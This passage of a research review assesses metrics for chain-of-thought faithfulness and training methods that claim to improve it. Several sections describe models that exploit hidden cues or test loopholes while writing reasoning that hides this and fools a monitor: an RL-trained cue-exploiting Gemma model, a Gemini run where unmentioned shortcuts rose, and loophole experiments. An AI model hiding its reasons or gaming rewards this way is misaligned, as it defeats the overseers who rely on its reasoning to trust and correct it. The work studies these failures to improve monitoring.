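| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Removing steps hardly changes the answer | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Judge model's rating | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

(The first two rows cover 633 traces from two models, and the judge's row covers all 1,303.)

Knowing that an answer was wrong identified unfaithful traces at least as well as any purpose-built metric, and only the judge model did better. Among wrong answers, which accounted for 69% of the unfaithful traces, none of the metrics was detectably better than guessing.

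The step-removal metric did worse than guessing. It measures how much the probability of the answer changes when one step is removed, and a large change counts as a sign of faithfulness. But among correct answers, the average change was 0.230 for faithful traces and 0.405 for unfaithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, whereas a made-up justification no longer supports the answer without it. The metric would then measure how much the answer depends on the text. They note that Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva also found related metrics performing below chance in a separate study with constructed ground truth.

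Length explained another apparent success. The number of steps that did not follow from the question or earlier steps gave an AUROC of 0.626 on correct answers, but the total number of steps gave 0.622. The share of unsupported steps, which corrects for length, was no better than guessing.

These comparisons are only as reliable as the human labels, and people cannot observe faithfulness directly. The annotators probably knew which answers were correct, so a wrong answer may have made a trace look worse to them. In an earlier version of the labels, 52% of the unfaithfulness was on wrong answers, rather than 69%. The step-removal result is harder to attribute to the annotators, because it recurred on traces that Angdembay and colleagues labelled by experiment, where the metric's AUROC was 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B. But their faithful examples were all problems that the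 model had solved without help, so this result is better evidence for their explanation of the metric than for the accuracy of the human labels.

### Testing metrics on planted reasons

Researchers can avoid relying on human labels by controlling the reason for a model's answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit one copy of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

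A good metric $F$ should give the faithful explanation $u_i$ a higher score than the unfaithful one $v_i$. Diagnosticity is how often it does so, with ties counting as half:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[F(u_i) > F(v_i)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[F(u_i) = F(v_i)]\right)$$

A metric that assigned random scores would get 0.5. The results for two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order, were:

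| Metric | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |

The filler tokens metric did best overall. It was also the only one to score significantly better than guessing on the multi-step questions, which are the closest to the reasoning that people want traces to explain. A fourth task used analogies between cities and countries, but the edits often failed there. CC-SHAP scored 0.32 on that task with one model and 0.94 with the other.

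These scores are for continuous versions of the corruption metrics, which measure how far the answer's probability falls. The more common yes-or-no versions, which only check whether the answer changes, scored much lower. For Qwen-2.5-7B, switching the filler-token metric to yes-or-no lowered its score from 0.83 to 0.50 on fact-checking and from 0.68 to 0.50 on multi-step questions. Ties probably explain this, since the edited model answers "no" whether it is given the right explanation, the wrong one or only dots.

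In their later study of cue-hiding traces, Zaman and Srivastava used the yes-or-no version of the filler-token test. Passing it still shows that the answer depended on the trace. But in the editing experiment, the same kind of test could not distinguish true reasons from false ones, so a pass is weak evidence that the trace gives the true reason.

The editing experiment also has limits. In the main version, the edit is a sentence in the prompt, so a metric can score well by favouring explanations that repeat the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava also tried changing the model's weights, and average results on the three tasks where this was possible did not differ significantly, except on fact-checking. They wrote most of the explanations themselves to make sure the reasons differed. The method also works only for metrics that can score explanations the model didn't write. Cue acknowledgement, the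 most widely used faithfulness metric, needs the model to write its own trace, so it cannot be tested this way.

### Constructed cases and natural ones

Training a model to hide its reasons provides a different kind of case in which we know whether the reasoning is faithful. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to exploit cues in multiple-choice questions while inventing plausible reasoning. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with a cue and 38% without one, and it never mentioned the cue. A metric that rates these traces as faithful is wrong. Rating them all as unfaithful doesn't show that a metric is accurate on other models, because it might rate every trace that way, so a proper test also needs traces known to be faithful.

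Even with both kinds of trace, good performance on constructed cases may not carry over to natural ones. Angdembay and colleagues tested this with probes. They built two sets of unfaithful traces:

- **Instructed justifications.** The researchers gave the model the correct answer to a mathematics problem and told it to write convincing reasoning. For comparison, they used traces in which the same model had solved a problem without help.
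- **Silent switches.** They took problems that the model had got wrong and added a remark suggesting the correct answer. They kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the remark.

The instructed set was the better controlled of the two, since both groups of traces came from the same pool of problems and ended in correct answers. Probes separated its faithful and unfaithful traces in all seven models tested. But when the researchers applied the Llama-3.1-8B probe to human-labelled wrong answers, its AUROC averaged 0.431 across layers, no better than guessing. The probe trained on silent switches averaged 0.616 (p = 0.017). A probe trained only on the questions did not transfer, so differences in difficulty probably do not explain the result.

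The advantage of silent switches was modest and depended on the source of the problems. For Qwen-2.5-7B, probes trained on mathematics problems did not transfer, while those trained on logic problems transferred slightly in an exploratory test. The labels were also noisy. Llama got 59% of the same problems right when the researchers asked them again without the remark, so many of the switches may have happened by chance. For the problems that Llama failed on two further attempts, the average was 0.596, but with only 47 traces this was no longer statistically significant.

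The result is a reason to be cautious about validating metrics on artificial data. Telling a model to justify a given answer produces clear labels, but the resulting traces may have little in common with those it writes when it rationalises unprompted.

### Looking inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal workings also depend on the method, so they may not settle disagreements between metrics. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) show this in *Schrödinger's CoT* with a simple task, adding two three-digit numbers. The model they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, breaks the sum into steps such as 111 + 400 = 511 and 511 + 30 = 541. They changed a digit in one step, for instance turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the next result became 641.

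On average, the result followed the changed digit 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered one about half the time and otherwise gave the original. By the usual reasoning, many steps were unfaithful because the model didn't rely on what it had written.

The researchers then let the model keep writing after the change. In a sample of 60 hand-labelled continuations, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the other 23.3%, it reached the right answer by adding steps to explain the error away or by ignoring its reasoning. So the model usually detected the mistake, and may have stopped relying on the step for that reason. Without the mistake, it might have relied on the step completely.

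Kang and colleagues made the same change at different depths of the network by replacing the internal activations instead of the text. For one of the addition steps, changes in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly produced the original. They think that the model uses its early layers to detect inconsistencies, that a change in the middle layers arrives too late for this check, and that by the late layers the model has already settled on a result. A researcher who tested only the middle layers would conclude that the step was faithful, while one who edited the text would conclude that it often was not.

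The same problem affects every metric that relies on corrupting a trace. A model that is better at spotting errors will ignore more of them and appear less faithful, even if it follows its undamaged traces just as closely. This could be another way that ability influences the scores.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, also found that results vary with depth. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features resembling concepts, to compare a model answering directly with the same model answering after a trace. They measured how much the active features overlapped, then removed the shared features from the direct answer and recorded how far its probability fell.

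The overlap was fairly high across five models, but it was a poor predictor of the causal effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The effect generally peaked in the middle-to-late layers. It stayed high across most layers of the Qwen3 models but was concentrated in a few layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A study of a single layer could therefore rank these models differently depending on the layer.

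Removing random features had almost no effect, so the shared features mattered to the answer. But some of them, such as features for giving an answer in the expected format, may have little to do with the trace's reasoning. Comparing the direct answer with a trace for a different question would show how much overlap occurs even when the trace is unrelated. Wang and colleagues found that the causally important concepts were not always stated in the trace, so even a large effect from removing shared features does not show that a reader could learn the reasons for the answer by reading it.

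Tools for examining a model's internals can have difficulty isolating a hidden behaviour even when researchers know what it is. Singhal and Kumar examined their cue-exploiting model with a tool trained on the original version, expecting the tool to fail wherever training had added something new. It located most of the change in layers 20 to 23 and found two features active on every tested prompt but never in the original model. But it could not separate the reading of cues from harmless changes in format. The signal specific to cues was about a tenth of the total change. An investigator who did not already know about the hidden behaviour might have mistaken the whole change for a new writing style.

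### Choosing measures for a fix

For two measures to support each other, they need to work differently. The filler-token and early-answering tests both remove text from the trace and measure whether the answer changes, so a model that can answer without its trace will do badly on both. Agreement between a cue test and a mediation analysis would be more informative, because the cue test is based on what the trace contains and the mediation analysis measures the trace's effect on the answer. These two can still share a weakness if the same judge model is used to select the traces for both.

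It also helps to know how often each measure is wrong. Zaman and Srivastava's cheaper judge flagged 31% of the traces that acknowledged a cue and 11% of those that did not. At those rates, a real 10-point rise in acknowledgement would appear as a rise of only 2 points. A second metric this insensitive could miss a real improvement, so a flat score would be weak evidence against the fix. Researchers can estimate these error rates on traces with known causes, preferably including some that resemble natural cases.

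Finally, the researcher needs to measure something that the fix should not change. For a prompt that encourages disclosure, this could be accuracy and confidence on questions without a cue. If acknowledgement and the indirect effect both rise while accuracy and confidence stay the same, greater faithfulness becomes a more plausible explanation. If confidence also rises, it could account for the larger indirect effect, and the two measures no longer provide separate support. The researcher should write down the expected pattern before running the tests, including any metric that should not change. For instance, a prompt that only gets a model to disclose its reasons would not obviously make the answer depend more on the trace, so an unchanged filler-token score would not be evidence against it.

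## Held-out tests of faithfulness gains

A researcher can also choose the second measure before building the fix and keep it out of development. The researcher then tunes the fix on one metric and scores the result on others, much as Koretz used audit tests to check gains on official school tests.

### What to hold out

Researchers often call a test held out when only the questions are new. Suppose a developer trains a model to mention the professor's opinion in questions like the one about the frying pan. The developer could then test the model in four ways, listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

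| What is new | Example | What a gain makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A professor's opinion about which glue to use | Memorised traces | A habit of mentioning professors |
| Cue types | Metadata that lists D as the answer | Dependence on one cue's wording | A habit of mentioning any suggestion |
| Datasets | Cues in medical exam questions | Dependence on one subject or format | The same habit, or the scorer's errors |
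| Metrics | Replacing the trace with dots | A habit of mentioning suggestions | Something that affects both metrics, such as confidence |

The order is rough, because a very unfamiliar cue can be a harder test than a similar dataset. The first three tests keep the same scoring rule, so a fix that exploits it will do well on all of them. The steering vectors that worked across cues, for example, had to pass only one kind of test.

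The new metric should also work differently from the old one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* divides its tests into three types by mechanism, which is a useful basis for choosing. A held-out metric becomes less independent when a developer uses it to select a fix, for example by scoring twenty prompts on it and keeping the best one.

### Training on one metric and scoring on six

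*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* uses a framework called FaithMATE to hold out metrics systematically. The researchers used three models (Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) and two multiple-choice datasets. OpenBookQA has elementary science questions, each with a relevant fact, and LogiQA has logic puzzles.

For each training question, the model wrote 40 traces at a high temperature, and one metric scored them all. The highest-scoring trace became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The researchers then trained the model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the preferred trace more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both traces and minimises

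$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred trace, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the original model. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from the original. The loss falls as the preferred trace gains probability relative to the rejected one.

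The six metrics were the four corruption tests, CC-SHAP, and a version of the unlearning test that counts the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. The corruption tests measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. A larger fall is better for early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens, but the ideal for paraphrasing is no fall. CC-SHAP took about five minutes per trace, so the researchers used it only for evaluation. They left out cue acknowledgement because Young had shown that its scores depend heavily on the scorer.

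Training raised the metric it targeted in 29 of 30 DPO runs and 26 of 30 SFT runs. The table shows how often other metrics also rose.

| Trained on | Scored on | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corruption metric | The other corruption metrics | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| A corruption metric | CC-SHAP | 20 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| A corruption metric | Unlearning | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Unlearning | Corruption metrics and CC-SHAP | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |

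If training had no systematic effect on the other metrics, they would rise by chance in about 36 of 72 cases. On OpenBookQA they rose in 45, which is not far above that, and the cases are not independent because they share models and questions. Gains on corruption metrics carried over to unlearning more reliably, in 40 of 48 cases overall. CC-SHAP also rose often, but it did little better than guessing in most of Zaman and Srivastava's tests with planted reasons, so its rises add less support than their number alone would.

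The researchers recommend unlearning as the training target because its gains spread more consistently to other metrics. This conclusion depends partly on their excluding a run in which Llama3.1-8B did very badly on the corruption metrics after SFT on LogiQA with unlearning as the target. They kept the runs with the same model, dataset and training method that targeted a corruption metric. Including the excluded run changes 23 of 25 to 24 of 30. Unlearning gains then carried over to the other metrics in 48 of 60 cases (80%), and corruption gains carried over to unlearning in 40 of 48 (83%), so neither direction is clearly more consistent.

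Unlearning still has some advantage as a training target. With the missing run included, training on it raised the four corruption metrics in 36 of 48 cases (75%), while training on one corruption metric raised the others in 96 of 144 (67%). But unlearning takes far longer to measure, at about 20 minutes per trace compared with a fraction of a second for filler tokens. On both datasets, the average unlearning gain from training on filler tokens was about four-fifths of the gain from training on unlearning directly. On LogiQA, however, two of the six runs accounted for all of the gain from filler tokens.

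### A doubled score that did not spread

Averages over many runs can hide very different outcomes. These are the scores for Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA after DPO:

| Metric | Original model | Trained on adding mistakes | Trained on early answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes | 0.097 | 0.191 | 0.122 |
| Early answering | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.148 |
| Filler tokens | 0.155 | 0.163 | 0.154 |
| Paraphrasing (ideal: 0) | −0.022 | −0.038 | −0.004 |
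| Unlearning | 0.225 | 0.235 | 0.288 |

Training on the adding-mistakes metric doubled its score. The early-answering score stayed flat, and the small rises in the filler-token and unlearning scores were within the margin of error. The paraphrasing score moved further from zero, meaning that rewording the trace affected the answer more than before. A researcher who measured only adding mistakes could have reported that faithfulness had doubled.

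Training on early answering produced a smaller gain on its own metric but a more convincing pattern overall. Scores for adding mistakes and unlearning also rose, and the paraphrasing score moved closer to zero. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point, so better answers are unlikely to explain much of these changes. Surprisingly, the score for filler tokens, the metric most similar to early answering, did not improve.

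The adding-mistakes test replaces one word of the trace with its opposite, and the researchers found a way for training to raise this score without making the trace more faithful. They read the Qwen2.5-7B traces with the largest gains on each corruption metric. Eight of these had top gains only on adding mistakes. All eight originally contained redundant explanation, and training cut their average length from 899 to 730 characters while leaving the core argument unchanged. A model can recover from one wrong word when the trace makes its point three times, but may not when the trace makes it only once. Cutting repetition can therefore raise the score even if the trace describes the model's reasons no better than before. This may also have happened in Llama.

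Whether a gain on one metric spreads to another depends on the training method as well as the pair of metrics. When the researchers used SFT instead of DPO on the same model and target, early answering rose by 0.050, adding mistakes by 0.088 and filler tokens by 0.067, but paraphrasing moved 0.058 further from zero.

### Reliance or fragility

The largest gains came from merging models. Training changes a model's weights, and the researchers added together the changes from two separately trained models. In Llama3.1-8B, they combined the models trained on early answering and on filler tokens:

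| Metric | Original model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.121 | 0.376 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.097 | 0.226 |
| Filler tokens | 0.155 | 0.380 |
| Paraphrasing (ideal: 0) | −0.022 | −0.040 |

The first three scores roughly doubled or tripled. Before merging, the two models had raised the early answering score by only 0.027 and 0.047, while the merged model raised it by 0.256. Both had also improved the paraphrasing score, but the merged model's was worse than the original model's. The same was true of all 18 merged models in the study, six for each of the three original models.

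If the merged model relies more on the content of its reasoning, deleting or corrupting that reasoning should affect its answers more. But the same effect could appear if the answers have become fragile, so that any unexpected text disturbs them. Adding two sets of weight changes can move a model far from the original, which could make it less stable. Scaling up the changes from just one of the trained models would show how much distance alone contributes to the effect.

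The paraphrasing result is some evidence that the merged model is fragile, but the sizes of the effects favour the explanation that it relies on its trace. Cutting off part of the trace lowered the model's confidence in its answer by 0.376, about nine times the effect of rewording it. The ratio was about five in the original model, or about eight using the paraphrasing score of −0.014 from another table in the paper. A model that was only fragile would probably react more similarly to truncation and rewording. A model that relies on its trace may also react slightly to rewording, since paraphrases are rarely perfect.

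A stricter test would check which answer the model switches to. *Position* distinguishes invariance, where changing the input should not change the output, from equivariance, where it should change the output in a corresponding way. Paraphrasing tests invariance. The other three tests count any fall in the original answer's probability, whether or not the new answer corresponds to the altered trace.

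In the frying-pan example, a tester could replace "Steel" with "Copper" in "Steel is the strongest of the four". A model that relies on its trace should switch to copper, while a fragile one might switch to any answer. The tester could also insert an irrelevant sentence, which should not change the answer. *Breaking the Chain* used a similar approach when it checked whether a mark followed an edited marking scheme.

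### Accuracy and coherence

Accuracy also rose in all 30 OpenBookQA runs, by an average of 7.8 percentage points with SFT and 6.3 with DPO. In one run, Qwen2.5-7B went from 79% to 99%. The researchers had not selected traces for correct answers, so selecting them by faithfulness score probably favoured something that also helps accuracy.

Coherence is a likely candidate. An answer's probability can fall further from a high starting point, so the highest-scoring of 40 traces will tend to lead to a confident answer. At the high temperature the researchers used, the lowest-scoring trace may well contradict itself. Training on such pairs could teach a model to write coherent traces and be more confident in its answers. Scores on the early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens tests could then all rise.

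The traces with the largest gains support this explanation. When a trace improved on several corruption metrics, the researchers usually found that its reasoning now agreed better with its answer. For example, when asked which wheel would stop a car quickest, Qwen2.5-7B initially reasoned that dry brake pads give the most friction, but chose the wheel with wet ones. After training, it still chose the wet pads, but reasoned that water "acts as a bonding agent". The trace's early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92 and its filler-token score from 0.21 to 0.65.

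Unlike the old trace, the new one supports the answer. But its claim about water is false, and the model may have invented it to justify an answer it would have given anyway. The two scores rose because the answer now depends more on the text, but this does not show that the text gives the real reason.

On LogiQA, accuracy hardly changed on average, yet gains on one corruption metric carried over to others more often than on OpenBookQA (51 of 72 cases compared with 45). Higher accuracy therefore cannot explain all of the shared gains. The gains could still come from higher confidence, which the researchers could check by comparing the probability of the original answer before corruption, with and without training.

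*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also links improved scores to greater certainty. It associates gains in monitorability with lower entropy, meaning less varied responses, in models trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. In more monitorable models, attention to the reasoning was also often lower while the answer was being written. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences a model, but greater reliance on the reasoning would more naturally increase attention to it.

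### Whether faithfulness is one property

FaithMATE interprets failed transfer differently, arguing that the corruption metrics capture distinct facets of faithfulness, so a gain on one need not appear on the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that includes the FaithMATE study, argues more broadly that no single metric is sufficient across all tasks and applications. On this view, the Llama model trained on adding mistakes may really have become more responsive to errors in its reasoning, and its flat early-answering score would not count against that.

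The results are inconclusive. Training on the adding-mistakes metric worsened scores on the paraphrasing metric in 8 of 12 runs. If both metrics measure the same property, a real improvement should have raised both scores, so training must have changed at least one score in some other way. If they measure different properties, training may have improved one at the expense of the other.

Further tests of the same facet could help show whether a gain is real. If the Llama model really responds more to errors, the gain should also appear when a tester changes a number, adds a false premise or reverses a conclusion. If it appears only when the tester replaces a word with its opposite, training has probably adapted the model to that test. A real gain in disclosure should also persist with new cues and a new scorer.

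If the gain carries over to other kinds of error but not to other facets of faithfulness, a researcher can claim only that the model's answers have become more responsive to mistakes in its traces. Calling the model more faithful in general would require evidence on the other facets too.

### New cues and new datasets

FaithMATE did not test disclosure, but other training studies have. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write traces that help another model predict their behaviour. The task model answers a question containing a cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and predicts what the task model would answer without the cue. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the task model rewrites the trace, up to ten times, until the simulator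 predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful rewrites more probable and the original traces less probable.

One question in the study was whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, with a remark that the user thought it was not. Adding the remark changed gpt-oss-120b's answer from wrong to not wrong. Before training, the model's trace did not discuss the user's opinion. After training, the trace included the case for calling the act wrong, followed by a statement that the model would adjust its answer to match the user's view. This account is consistent with the model's answer without the remark.

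Hase and Potts used the square root of g-mean2, the metric from *Monitoring Monitorability*, to score how well the simulator detected the cue's influence. The score therefore includes the control for unfollowed cues that the steering results lacked. Each question had only two options, so any switch was either towards the cued option or away from it.

| Model | Test | Before training | After training |
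|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | New questions, cue types used in training | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | New questions, new cue types | 35% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Science questions from a new dataset | 55% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Ethics questions from a new dataset | 36% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical exam questions from a new dataset | 25% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | New questions, cues against an option | 53% | 57% |

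Six cue types appeared in training and another six only in testing. Qwen3-235B did almost as well on the new ones. In the main experiments, a simulator that read only the answers did not improve, so the gains there came from the traces rather than from answers becoming easier to predict.

The last row is an exception. It covers cues that discourage an option, such as a comment marking an answer as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained the model directly on these cues. It reached a perfect score on the training questions but barely improved on new questions with the same cues, so even the weakest kind of held-out test showed that the gain was not general.

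Hase and Potts also tried questions without planted cues. Another model wrote variations on each question, for instance by changing "most" to "least", and the simulator predicted the task model's answer to the variation. Training directly on these variations raised prediction accuracy by about two percentage points on logical entailment problems, but did not help on MMLU. The gains also did not transfer between this setting and the one with cues.

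A further experiment suggests why. The researchers moved the cue to the second question, so the model had to describe how it would respond to a suggestion it had not yet seen. The model guessed which cue would appear and wrote about that one. Hase and Potts conclude that the method works less well when the model cannot tell which features need explaining. The model may have learned to report suggestions it can see without learning to explain its other reasons.

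This study tested on held-out cue types and datasets but used the same kind of score throughout, and the simulator that selected the training traces also scored the results. Corruption or unlearning tests would show whether the gains extend to other kinds of score. Cue use also needs checking because the method gives extra weight to traces that correct a wrong prediction, and most of these come from cases where the model followed a cue. Hase and Potts warn that too much extra weight can make the model follow cues more often, and they chose a weight that kept cue use roughly constant in large models.

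### Training without cues

A stronger design leaves cues out of training. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* does this with a method called CoT Gradient, which rewards the model only for correct answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the prompt, trace and answer all contribute directly to updates to the model's weights. In CoT Gradient, only the trace does, which should encourage the model to improve its reasoning instead of learning shortcuts from prompt to answer.

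The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with no cues, then added wrong answers as hints to 1,000 test problems. Models trained with CoT Gradient followed the hints about as often as models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinarily trained models explicitly acknowledged the hints less often as training went on, while the rate stayed stable with CoT Gradient. CoT Gradient therefore prevented a decline in disclosure but did not make the model less likely to follow wrong hints.

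The paper also reports an implicit acknowledgement rate of about 90% with CoT Gradient. This rate is less informative if it counts any trace containing the hinted number, as the similar measure in the paper's arithmetic experiment does. When a model follows a hint, the hinted number is its answer, so any trace that ends with the answer would count as an acknowledgement.

The gradient-based metrics also improved, with answers depending less on the prompt and more on the trace. These metrics are not fully independent of CoT Gradient, because it changes how gradients from the same parts of the text update the model. The test with wrong hints is better evidence, since training used neither the hints nor any measure of acknowledgement.

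In the arithmetic experiment, where training did include hints, the researchers also tested whether mentions of the hint in the trace affected the answer. They changed the hinted number in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects. With ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient, changing the trace had about as large an effect as changing the prompt, or a larger one, so the number in the trace was influencing the answer.

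### Rewards and penalties on the trace

Training that rewards or penalises the reasoning text directly can make a trace look better while making it less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

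*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* studies a similar effect in experiments with deliberate loopholes. In one, a coding model could earn the full reward by writing code that passed only the two tests it had seen. In another, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers also rewarded the models when a monitor reading the trace found no sign of cheating. The models kept exploiting the loopholes but learned to write traces that looked honest.

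To counter this, the researchers added a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much a trace reveals about the output that follows it. For attempt $i$ at question $x$, with trace $z_i$ and output $o_i$, they estimate it as

$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

The first term is high when the output is probable given its own trace, and the second when it is probable given the traces from all $K = 16$ attempts at the same question. The reward is therefore largest when a trace makes its own output more probable than the other traces do. With this reward, the monitor remained accurate on both the coding and mathematics tasks.

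Coverage, a held-out measure, is how completely the trace contains the reasoning behind the answer. A judge model rated it on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Task | Task reward only | With monitor reward | With monitor and mutual-information rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.81 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| Mathematics | 2.13 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.47 |

On the ordinary mathematics problems, nearly all of the increase came from the monitor reward, which was teaching the model to hide its shortcuts, even though the final column seems to show a success on every task. A judge looking for a complete argument may rate an invented one highly. Coverage was not used in training, yet it rose while the traces became more misleading. Monitor accuracy revealed the problem because the researchers could check independently whether each output exploited a loophole.

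Models might also game the mutual-information reward by copying their answers into their traces. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B with a prompt saying that reasoning that made the answer predictable would earn a reward. At least two copies of the answer appeared in 55% of traces, compared with 4% under a standard prompt. With a second prompt, which described the estimator and how to exploit it, the figure was 26%. With that prompt but only the task reward, it was 2%, so the mutual-information reward caused most of the copying.

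The researchers consider the effect on the reward too small to matter, and their judge found explicit attempts at gaming in only about 1% of traces. Still, the mutual-information estimate was about a quarter higher with the first prompt than with the standard one (0.064 compared with 0.051). Coverage, the held-out measure, did not rise with the reward in this case; it was lower with the first prompt (3.52 compared with 3.81).
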